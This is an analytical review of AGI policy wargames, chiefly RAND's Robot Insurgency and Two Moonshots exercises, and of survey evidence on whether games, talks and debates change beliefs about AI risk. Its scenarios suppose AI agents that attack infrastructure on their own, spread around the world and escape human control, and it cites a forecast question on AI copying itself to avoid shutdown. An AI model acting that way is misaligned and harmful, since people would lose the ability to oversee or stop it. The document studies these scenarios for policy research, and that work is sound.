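RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues' figures add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations. All 11 people in the fourth run had government experience, while 11 of the 12 in the third run were analysts, nine of them junior. The results therefore combine the recommendations of officials and analysts.

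The scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The response participants wanted depended on whom they blamed. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to act forcefully to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks quickly, before the AI could spread. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time, so participants wanted a fast way to identify the attacker. They also looked for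 "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

One week later in the story, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own and were spreading around the world. All four groups now said cooperation with China was vital and that a back channel set up in advance would help. All four also wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

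Smith and colleagues single out three capabilities as participants' priorities:

- a way to analyze AI models and cyberattacks quickly, perhaps in partnership with AI companies, where most of the talent works
- more resilient infrastructure, with secure communications and backup systems
- a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down

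In the two runs where participants discussed what to tell the public, some thought that civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The scenario steered participants toward some of these answers. The organizers withheld the attacker's identity and invited participants to discuss it, so attribution was almost certain to seem important. From the start of the scenario, the government was also considering a shutdown of digital systems, so it is less surprising that every group asked how a shutdown would work.

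None of the seven capabilities and five playbooks in the report would slow AI development. One playbook would help developers keep working during an attack, because some participants in every run thought that defending against AI would require more AI. Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, so they mainly asked participants how to respond to one. The recommendations therefore don't show that policy professionals prefer preparing for a rogue AI to preventing one. Someone who favors strict limits on AI development could easily have given the same answers, since limits would come too late for agents that had already escaped.

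### China's moonshot and an American claim of AGI

In the first turn of the Two Moonshots scenario, which involves no attack, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

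*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the exercise. Participants had to decide whether to believe technical claims by China and the company, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to help American AI companies. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

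Participants disagreed about how hard the United States should race to build AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

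This is the clearest evidence in RAND's reports that beliefs about AI risk and policy preferences are linked. Participants in the same run heard the same briefings but made different recommendations, so the briefings alone can't explain the disagreement. Many probably already held their views about China and AI safety. If so, a game that made someone more worried about losing control of AI might also make them more interested in a deal with China.

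But there are other explanations. A participant playing the defense secretary may stress the Chinese threat because that is the defense secretary's job. Someone who already wants to beat China may also play down the dangers of AI to make racing look more reasonable. RAND could have told these explanations apart by privately asking participants which danger worried them more before assigning roles. Asking again after the exercise would have shown whether anyone had changed their mind.

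### Engineered viruses and lost jobs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

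Participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would also help against a natural pandemic, and public health experts were asking for it long before anyone worried about AI-designed viruses. A participant could therefore sincerely recommend it without having changed their mind about AI.

RAND's largest set of results comes from 26 games about economic disruption, which it ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines the Economic Crisis scenario with one called Business and Civil Society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could rapidly put entire categories of workers out of a job. The report concludes that the disruption could overwhelm existing safety nets and outpace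 every tool the government now has.

RAND built both scenarios around severe economic disruption from AI, which explains some of the agreement across the 26 games. Players who warned of mass job losses were partly repeating what the organizers had told them. Their view that safety nets would fail is more informative because it draws on their knowledge of existing programs, though many of them may have held that view before they played.

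In another RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) examine what businesses and civil society can do about AI risks without waiting for governments. Their recommendations are hard to trace to a game because the study combines five RAND exercises with published research and interviews with practitioners. They suggest, for example, that insurers and large customers should reward AI developers for managing risk well, and that employers and unions should plan for retraining. Even a small company could put a named executive in charge of AI and keep a list of how it uses AI.

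According to Cibralic and colleagues, all three sources supported their main finding, that businesses and civil society are well placed to help manage these risks. This makes the finding more credible, because it doesn't depend on how RAND designed its games. But it also means people could reach the same conclusion without playing a game.

### Officials in Europe, Canada and NATO

The three European exercises used the same method with a different crisis. Shamir and colleagues had senior officials play cabinet members whose government had publicly backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting the government's mistake. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards as open weights, which anyone can download and run, so the officials could no longer contain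 the problem by pressuring one company.

The officials argued about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. They also wanted to be able to evaluate AI models independently, because in the exercise they had to rely on the developer's own assessment. Participants in Two Moonshots had wanted something similar. Americans and Europeans therefore agreed, though both scenarios gave participants technical claims that they had no good way to check. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped organize the European exercises, already does the kind of work the officials recommended, since it tests advanced AI models for the British government.

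CIGI, a Canadian think tank, based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. Participants came from government, universities and business, and gave feedback during and after the workshop.

FDD (2026), a foreign policy think tank in Washington, describes a NATO exercise on attacks that combine AI, cyber operations and disinformation. Some participants were in Poland and others joined from their home countries. One observer thought the teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require, and that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". This is useful for understanding how officials behave under pressure, but it doesn't show whether they left more worried about AI.

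As of December 2026, no organizer of an AGI exercise for legislators, ministries or international bodies seems to have published a survey of participants' beliefs, whether taken before and after the exercise or only afterwards.

### A recommendation in role and a change of mind

Without such surveys, what officials recommend in an exercise doesn't show what the exercise taught them, because a recommendation can change while the preferences behind it stay the same. Suppose an official starts Robot Insurgency believing that the United States should confront China if China attacks, and should work with China if an AI escapes human control. In the first turn, the official suspects China and recommends mobilizing the military. In the second, the official learns that AI agents were responsible and recommends cooperation. The official has reversed their advice in less than two hours without changing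 their preferences.

An official's real policy preferences can also change while their advice in the exercise stays the same. Another official might recommend shutting down infected machines in both turns. At first they assume a shutdown would be easy, but during the discussion they realize that the government has no list of the machines and no agreement with the companies that make them. They go home wanting the government to fix this now.

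To detect a change like this, organizers would have to ask participants about the real world before they receive their roles and again after they leave them. They could ask, for example, "Should the United States set up a back channel with China on rogue AI this year?" Participants may strongly want a back channel in a scenario where AI agents are taking over factories, yet still think American diplomats have more urgent things to discuss with China today. The facilitator's request to look back at the first turn can't replace these questions, because participants answer it in front of the whole group and about a fictional attack.

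The call for response plans is the recommendation most likely to predate the exercises. Joel Predd, who co-wrote both the Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots reports, had written a paper in 2025 on "the urgent need for contingency plans for AGI futures", and Smith and colleagues cite it when they explain why RAND created the series. A speaker in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* likewise urges the government to prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control. Many participants in Robot Insurgency were analysts RAND chose for their knowledge of AI policy, so they may have heard this argument before. One of the exercise's three research questions was also which playbooks needed to be written, which made it almost certain that participants would want some.

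A group can also arrive at this type of recommendation through ordinary discussion, without a game. FAS's *AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting where members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed AGI with experts from several organizations. Like the Robot Insurgency groups, they considered "no-regrets" steps the government could take against misuse and loss of control. RAND experts attended, so the meeting was not fully independent of RAND's thinking.

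### Looking for gaps instead of measuring persuasion

RAND's researchers could reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that they did not design the exercises to measure persuasion. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a policy problem or how they affect each other. AGI fits this description well. If experienced people keep asking the same question in a simulated crisis, analysts can try to answer it before a real one, even if those people had thought of it years earlier. The short format helps because RAND can repeat it with many audiences, who may notice different problems.

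All four Robot Insurgency groups recommended responses that required coordinating with companies, other countries and civil society. Only one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so the government might have no reliable way to contact these partners. A point raised by one group is little evidence of what participants generally think, but this one exposes a serious weakness in the other groups' plans.

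The exercises provide less evidence about whether the recommendations would work. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with participants who can identify the attacker quickly or whose infrastructure is better protected, so RAND could see whether these capabilities lead to better decisions. The researchers might also give participants finished playbooks to criticize. These exercises would test the recommendations better than asking more groups what they want, although they still would not show whether anyone's beliefs had changed.

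RAND's Girven also calls the exercises a growing body of evidence on how people reason about AGI, and hopes to learn where experts' intuitions agree and differ. Private surveys would help with that, and RAND has had many chances to run them. Girven counted more than 1,400 player hours in the first 52 runs, or about 700 places at two-hour exercises. If every player had estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe before and after, RAND could have detected an average shift of about 3 percentage points. This assumes the same variation in answers, and the same similarity between players in a session, as in the earlier examples. The questions would have taken each player a few minutes.

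## Belief shifts measured after talks, debates and other AI games

Researchers have asked people the same questions about AI before and after a public talk, a two-month debate and a game about biased hiring software. The results give some idea of how much a few hours, or even weeks, of such activities can change people's beliefs about AI, though none of them was a strategy game.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

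The Harvard event of March 11, 2026 was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

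Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In their main question, they asked attendees how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

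Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split at least that lopsided toward rises would have occurred about once in 17,000 tries, so random variation in people's answers is very unlikely to explain it. Attendees also rated their agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent, while the share who agreed at all, which had little room to rise, went from 93 to 96 percent.

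Both researchers had a stake in the event, since Soares had co-written the book and given the talk, and Kestin had led the conversation. Everyone in the room also knew which answer the speaker thought was right. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to agree with him, but Kestin and Soares accept that some pressure may have remained. A second survey a month later would have helped to show whether people had changed their minds or were just being polite.

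The answer ranges also make the size of the shift less certain. A move from 59 to 61 percent would cross into the next range and count as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41 to 59 percent would stay within one range and count as no change. Some of the 54 people who gave the same answer twice may therefore have changed their minds somewhat, and some of the recorded changes may have been tiny.

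### Attendees who did not answer twice

About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 completed the first survey, before the event, and 113 completed the second, afterwards, but only 89 completed both. Forty answered only the first, and about 27 answered neither. People who were unimpressed may have been more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey.

The 89 matched participants moved by an average of 6.4 points. If we cautiously assume that the other 91 attendees, with missing answers, did not change their minds, the average shift across all 180 people is about 3.2 points, half the published figure.

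The average increase for the whole audience could be lower than 3.2 points. It would be zero if the other 91 people had lowered their estimates by an average of about 6.3 points, but this seems unlikely, since few of the matched participants lowered theirs. It could also be 6.4 points, if those 91 people reacted like the matched participants. A plausible range for the whole audience is therefore about 3 to 6 points, before adjusting for people who gave the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

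Organizers of a strategy game could avoid most of this uncertainty, because a facilitator with 12 players around a table can wait until everyone has filled in the second form. But results from small groups are more affected by chance. In the earlier example of ten games with 12 players each, the standard error was 3.3 points, so even a rise as large as the one at Harvard would fall just short of statistical significance.

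### Newcomers changed their minds most

After the event, Kestin and Soares asked attendees how much they had previously heard or read about the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence. People who had heard only a little changed their beliefs much more than people who had heard a great deal.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
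| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as Kestin's question whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The experts may also have heard Soares's arguments many times before.

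The wider pattern is more convincing because all the groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved further. But people rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk. Someone who had just changed their mind might have concluded that they couldn't have known much before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

If games work similarly, the results will depend heavily on who plays. The 42 people at Harvard who knew a great deal or called themselves experts shifted by about 1 point on average. A strategy game that was just as persuasive might have almost no measurable effect on AI researchers but a large effect on officials who had never considered the subject. Under the assumptions used earlier, even surveys from all 43 Intelligence Rising games could not detect a shift of 1 point.

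Attendees' mean confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among people who had known only a little. People whose risk estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these attendees had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make people more confident even if the speaker is wrong.

This rise in confidence contrasts with Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators believe that players become less sure about future AI progress. If they are right, a game and a talk could change people's average risk estimates similarly but move their confidence in opposite directions. Researchers could easily test this by asking players how confident they are before and after a game.

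The Harvard result doesn't show that a four-hour game would shift people's beliefs more than a one-hour talk. Soares spent his time arguing for one conclusion, while players of a strategy game also have to think about chip exports, elections and what the other teams are hiding. The Harvard question also wouldn't measure everything players might learn from a game. Respondents had to assume that nobody would do much to hold AI companies back, so a player who had become more pessimistic about governments might give the same answer as before.

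### Four months of debate between forecasters

A longer discussion doesn't necessarily produce a larger shift. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists in those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants explained their forecasts to each other and could earn bonuses for combining persuasive explanations with good predictions of other participants' forecasts.

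Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

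Several participants blamed the format when they discussed the announcement online. One had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread. Another usually waited more than a week for feedback, had forgotten most of the details by the time it came, and never felt connected to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Strategy games avoid these problems because players sit together and answer each other within seconds, so the tournament is weak evidence that a game would fail to change minds.

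### Two months of calls between skeptics and worried experts

The institute's follow-up study removed many of these obstacles. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They later published the research in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

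In April and May 2023, a project funded by Open Philanthropy brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy staff recommended or approved experts for the worried group. Participants were paid by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds. Moderators stepped in when online discussions became combative. The skeptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind.

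Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, but their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so the direction of their shift depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

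Expressed as odds, the worried group's median fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the skeptics' median rose by a similar proportion, about a fifth. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and still more than 200 times the skeptics' at the end.

The Harvard survey could not have detected most of the skeptics' changes of mind. No skeptic ever gave an estimate above 3 percent, so all 11 would have chosen "under 5 percent" both times. A skeptic could have raised their estimate 40-fold, from 0.1 to 4 percent, without changing their answer. Organizers who expect skeptics at their games should therefore let them write in a number.

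### Changed estimates without agreement

Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their estimates for reasons other than correcting a typing error. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs and none raised them, while five skeptics raised theirs and four lowered them. The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began, but if Rosenberg and colleagues had asked only whether people's estimates had changed, about two-thirds could have said yes.

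*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports similarly ambiguous answers from researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave answers classified as "complicated." Some of the last group had learned when their theory applied and when their opponent's did. A player who tells a facilitator that a game changed how they think about AI could mean something just as limited.

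Some of the changes in the AI study came from events outside the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments or the public were taking the problem more seriously. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity would survive, so may have been no less worried than before.

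Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the news. A game that lasts one afternoon is less exposed to this problem if players fill in both surveys that day, but organizers who survey players again months later will face it too.

### Why good arguments did not close the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they didn't understand each other. At the end of the project, people in both groups could describe the other side's best arguments much as that side did. A game could likewise teach a skeptical official why some researchers fear losing control of AI without changing the official's estimate of the risk.

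Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the tournament looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. People may feel freer to do this with distant forecasts, because they won't soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which fits this explanation. But someone could also reasonably expect slow change for a decade and then disaster, which would produce the same pattern.

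Some of the forecasting questions will have answers by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, researchers can then examine whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead have systematically different views on existential risk. Players who become more worried after a strategy game will have to wait much longer to learn whether they were right to.

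The two groups in the follow-up study also trusted different kinds of evidence. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous AI seriously. One of the best test questions the participants found was whether, by 2030, evaluators would discover AI systems that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Even so, the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

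This is a problem for anyone who hopes to persuade skeptics with a game. One skeptic complained that the worried group spent too much time "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" based on theories with little connection to reality. Skeptics could see a strategy game about losing control of AI the same way. But when the worried participants tried to summarize the skeptics' best arguments, one mentioned the lack of a concrete story about how everyone would die. A game can supply such a story, but it can't resolve an objection another participant listed, that a story is a poor basis for a probability.

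Players might also change their minds because their peers do. For both groups in the study, a change of mind among their own peers would be one of the most informative signs about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would assume their peers had learned something important. A skeptic who sees several fellow skeptics become worried during a game might therefore change their view more than one who plays with strangers from the other camp.

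The participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and most had already thought hard about their forecasts. Their resistance is weak evidence of how a student or official with no settled view would respond. It is better evidence about experienced forecasters and AI researchers, and it is consistent with the small shifts among well-informed people at Harvard.

The study also shows that how much two groups appear to disagree can depend heavily on the question. The skeptics and the worried group differed widely on the risk of extinction by 2100, but both thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by then, with medians of 90 percent among skeptics and 88 percent among the worried. They also gave fairly similar probabilities to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent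 for the worried. But the skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

People with very different risk estimates can still want the same policies. One skeptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. A game could therefore greatly raise this person's estimate without changing what they wanted governments to do.

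### A game about biased hiring software

A master's thesis from Leiden University may be the closest thing to the missing evaluation of a strategy game. In *Exploring algorithmic bias through games*, Li (2025) surveyed 42 students before and after they played Echoes of Algorithm, a computer game Li had made about hiring discrimination.

The player is a journalist investigating why a well-qualified woman keeps getting rejected for jobs. A human resources manager defends the company's AI as fairer and more efficient than people. An engineer explains how old hiring data can carry past discrimination into new decisions, and how details such as commuting distance can disadvantage certain groups. The chief executive admits the system is flawed, but only when the player presents the right evidence.

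On Li's five-point scales, students' average rating of their own knowledge of algorithmic bias rose from 3.72 to 4.01, and their awareness that algorithms can be unfair rose from 3.40 to 3.83. Their trust in algorithms changed most clearly. The share who disagreed that algorithms deserve more trust than people because people are more biased rose from 36 percent before the game to 67 percent afterwards.

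Both average shifts were about half a standard deviation of the individual changes. If a strategy game shifted risk estimates by the same proportion, and individual changes had the 20-point standard deviation used in the earlier examples, the average player would move by about 10 points. Li's students played a single-player game, so one student's choices could not affect another's story. Their 42 sets of answers therefore contain more information than answers from 42 people who shared a few strategy games.

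But beliefs about AI catastrophe are probably harder to change than the beliefs Li measured. Students were told in the game that hiring software can be biased, and the survey then asked whether they knew this. The claim is also true, and Li based the story partly on a real recruiting system that Amazon abandoned after it learned to mark down women's résumés. Players of a strategy game have no comparable case from which to judge how likely AI is to escape human control.

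Li had no comparison group, so a short article might have taught the students just as much. They answered the second survey straight after playing, when the lesson was fresh and the desired answers were fairly obvious. Some of the most encouraging results don't measure change. Students said after the game that they would question decisions made only by AI, with an average score of 4.1 out of 5, but Li had not asked them this beforehand.

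Students who knew less again seemed to change more. Awareness of unfairness rose by 0.58 points among students from outside computing, AI and data science, and by 0.26 points among those who studied these subjects. The groups were small, but the pattern matches the one at Harvard despite the different topic, format and audience.

### A film workshop with the same question at both ends

Film-maker Martin Percy describes a less formal before-and-after comparison in *AI Basics*, drawn from dozens of sessions of a two-hour workshop. Participants watch four ten-minute interactive films and discuss each one. At the start and the end, Percy asks them whether AI is as important as the internet, the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of humans.

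The Industrial Revolution is the most common answer both times. The second most common is usually the internet at the start and the evolution of humans at the end. Percy concludes that people "often completely change their minds."

Percy's account gives no counts, and the change he describes could be very small. Suppose that in a group of 30, 15 people choose the Industrial Revolution, eight choose the internet and seven choose the evolution of humans. If one person switches from the internet to evolution, evolution moves into second place. Many more people could also have changed their answers, and the same shift in dozens of sessions would be hard to attribute to chance. Percy would need to publish the votes from each session to show how large the change was.

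The question is also about AI's importance rather than its danger. Someone who decides that AI matters as much as human evolution may be terrified or delighted by that. A player could leave a strategy game with the same belief, and a facilitator who heard this might wrongly count them as more worried about AI.

Percy's comparison with his earlier workshop on climate change is more informative. People at the climate sessions usually kept the opinions they came with, although many left feeling more passionate about them. Percy made both workshops and presumably wanted both to have an effect, so his enthusiasm alone doesn't explain why he saw people change their minds only at the AI workshop. He thinks many people haven't yet decided what they believe about AI. Groups that run games on several subjects could test this by giving players matched surveys at each game and comparing how far their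 answers move.

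## Who plays, and what self-selection does to the results

The people at the Harvard talk had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most players of AI futures games have also chosen to play, or belong to a group that did. This self-selection makes players different from people who stay away, so the same game might shift other people's beliefs by more or by less.

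### The players of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the best-documented players of any of these games, although the records describe groups and not individuals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort their 43 games as follows:

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Effective Altruism conferences | 5 |
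| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, eight entirely online, seven in the United States, and a total of seven in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore.

Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Only five games took place at its conferences, but they ranged from 20 to 60 players, for a total of between 140 and 260. If the other 38 games had the usual 8 to 12 players, then between about a quarter and almost half of all players took part at an Effective Altruism conference.

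In at least 10 games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so. Another 14 had at least a couple of players from one of these groups, bringing the total with such players to 39 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players tended to be younger, more educated and more affluent than the general population, though they give no figures for age or income.

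Some organizers looked for players who knew the subject. An old website for the game asked for test players and said some knowledge of AI, international relations or role-playing games would help. The instructions for the homemade version in *agi development role playing game* say players should already have a basic understanding of AGI's risks.

### Players who are already worried

A survey can't record much of a rise among people who start near the top of the scale. This ceiling effect makes a game look less persuasive than it is.

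Even before the talk, the Harvard audience's median risk estimate was about ten times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that 93 percent of the audience already considered AI extinction risk a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

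Strong agreement at Harvard rose from 73 to 85 percent, a gain of 12 points out of a possible 27, or 44 percent. If an audience where only 30 percent strongly agreed at first had made the same proportion of its possible gain, the rise would have been about 31 points. A less worried audience might also have been harder to persuade, but the size of the rise still depends on who was in the audience.

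Timelines have a similar limit. A player who in December 2026 expects AGI by 2028 can move that date at most two years earlier, but can move it decades later. A group of such players could easily come to expect AGI later on average, even if most of them found the game's fast progress convincing.

People can worry about AI without having heard the arguments about its risks. At Harvard, the newcomers' beliefs shifted the most, even though they started out about as worried as everyone else. Someone with a vague fear of AI may therefore still learn a lot from a game, while a player from an Effective Altruism conference has probably heard most of the arguments before.

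The mix of players can change the result even if the event stays the same. The Harvard audience shifted by an average of 6.4 points. If players with the same familiarity with AI risk had responded as they did at Harvard, an audience in which 60 percent had heard only a little about it, 30 percent a moderate amount and 10 percent a great deal would have shifted by an average of 10.5 points. An audience with 10 percent in the moderate group, 60 percent who had heard a great deal and 30 percent experts would have shifted by 1.6 points. Even if the experts had not moved at all, that second audience would have shifted by less than 3 points.

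### Players who are ready to change their minds

People who are curious about AI and willing to reconsider their views are more likely to spend an afternoon playing a game about it, while people who think AGI is science fiction probably won't sign up. This self-selection makes a game look more persuasive than it would be for people in general.

Suppose that playing would raise the risk estimates of 30 percent of a population by 15 percentage points and leave the other 70 percent unchanged. If everybody played, the average shift would be 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 points. But suppose the people whose estimates would rise are more likely to play, and make up 80 percent of the players. The average shift among players would then be 0.8 × 15, or 12 points, which is nearly three times as large.

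Surveying thousands of players would not correct for self-selection. It would only make the estimate of the 12-point shift more precise. A comparison group drawn from the same volunteers would not correct for it either. If researchers randomly chose half of the volunteers to play and asked the other half to wait, they would learn whether the game caused the shift, but only among people who volunteer.

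Openness and ceiling effects can also offset each other. If five out of every eight open-minded players were already at the top of the scale, only 30 percent of all players would record a rise. The average rise across all players would then be 4.5 points, which would match the population figure by coincidence. Researchers who saw only the average could not tell that two large errors had cancelled out.

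### Guests whom organizers want to influence

Some organizers choose players for their influence. RAND picks participants for their careers and knowledge, and Technology Strategy Roleplay has run "high-stakes games" to bring together important people from industry, government and civil society. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought federal officials and public safety leaders together near Washington for a similar event (*CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*, 2025).

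A survey of invited officials would probably exaggerate the effect on officials as a whole. Organizers find it easier to reach sympathetic people, and those who accept are likely to be more interested than those who decline. The survey could either overstate or understate the effect on the general public, because senior people often have settled views that may be harder to change than a student's.

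Some of the players in the 2026 documentary *Intelligence Rising* were already well informed about AI risk. Technology Strategy Roleplay gave £150,000 toward a film by Nice Light, which Cineuropa lists as the documentary's production company. The players named in SXSW London's listing include the retired generals Stanley McChrystal and Patrick Sanders, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Tallinn had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and both he and Harari signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI, so the game is very unlikely to have introduced either of them to the danger.

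Famous players also distort which results people hear about. If one general leaves a game alarmed and nine other guests leave unmoved, the general makes a better story. According to the Docville festival's page, Marc Warner, who developed the game in the film, wants world leaders to take the dangers of AI more seriously. An organizer with that aim has good reason to publicize the general's reaction, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

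### Players who skip the second survey

When unimpressed players skip the second survey, the average shift among those who answer it is larger than the average for all players. At Harvard, assuming that everyone with a missing answer had not changed their beliefs halved the average shift.

When players who didn't change their minds skip the second survey, the average shift looks larger than it was, especially if few players changed their minds. Suppose 30 of 100 players raise their estimate of AI risk by 15 points and the other 70 don't change theirs. If all 30 answer the second survey but only half of the other 70 do, the average shift appears to be 6.9 points instead of 4.5. If 80 players had raised their estimate by 15 points and half of the other 20 had skipped the survey, the average would appear to be 13.3 points instead of 12.

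Missing answers don't always inflate the result. A minister who leaves early for a vote in parliament may have been as impressed as anyone else. Players who were badly frightened might go home instead of filling in a form, which would make the shift look too small. But if organizers don't know who left or why, they can't rule out that the players who left were less impressed than those who stayed.

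Surveys of players require at least an accurate count of how many people played. Technology Strategy Roleplay had to estimate its total number of players, so it might not be able to calculate the survey response rate for some games. Online games need particular care because bored players can leave unnoticed.

### Are officials and AI staff the right yardstick?

Organizers can reply that a shift can be real even when players select themselves. In the invented example, the players' average estimate does rise by 12 points. The mistake is to treat that rise as the effect on the whole population.

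They can also say that the general public is the wrong comparison. Technology Strategy Roleplay's mission is to reach "prioritised decision-makers" in governments, technology companies and other relevant groups. The Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* page likewise describes the game's audience as "key decision-makers". If the game helps these people understand AI risk, it doesn't matter much that the average voter would find it boring.

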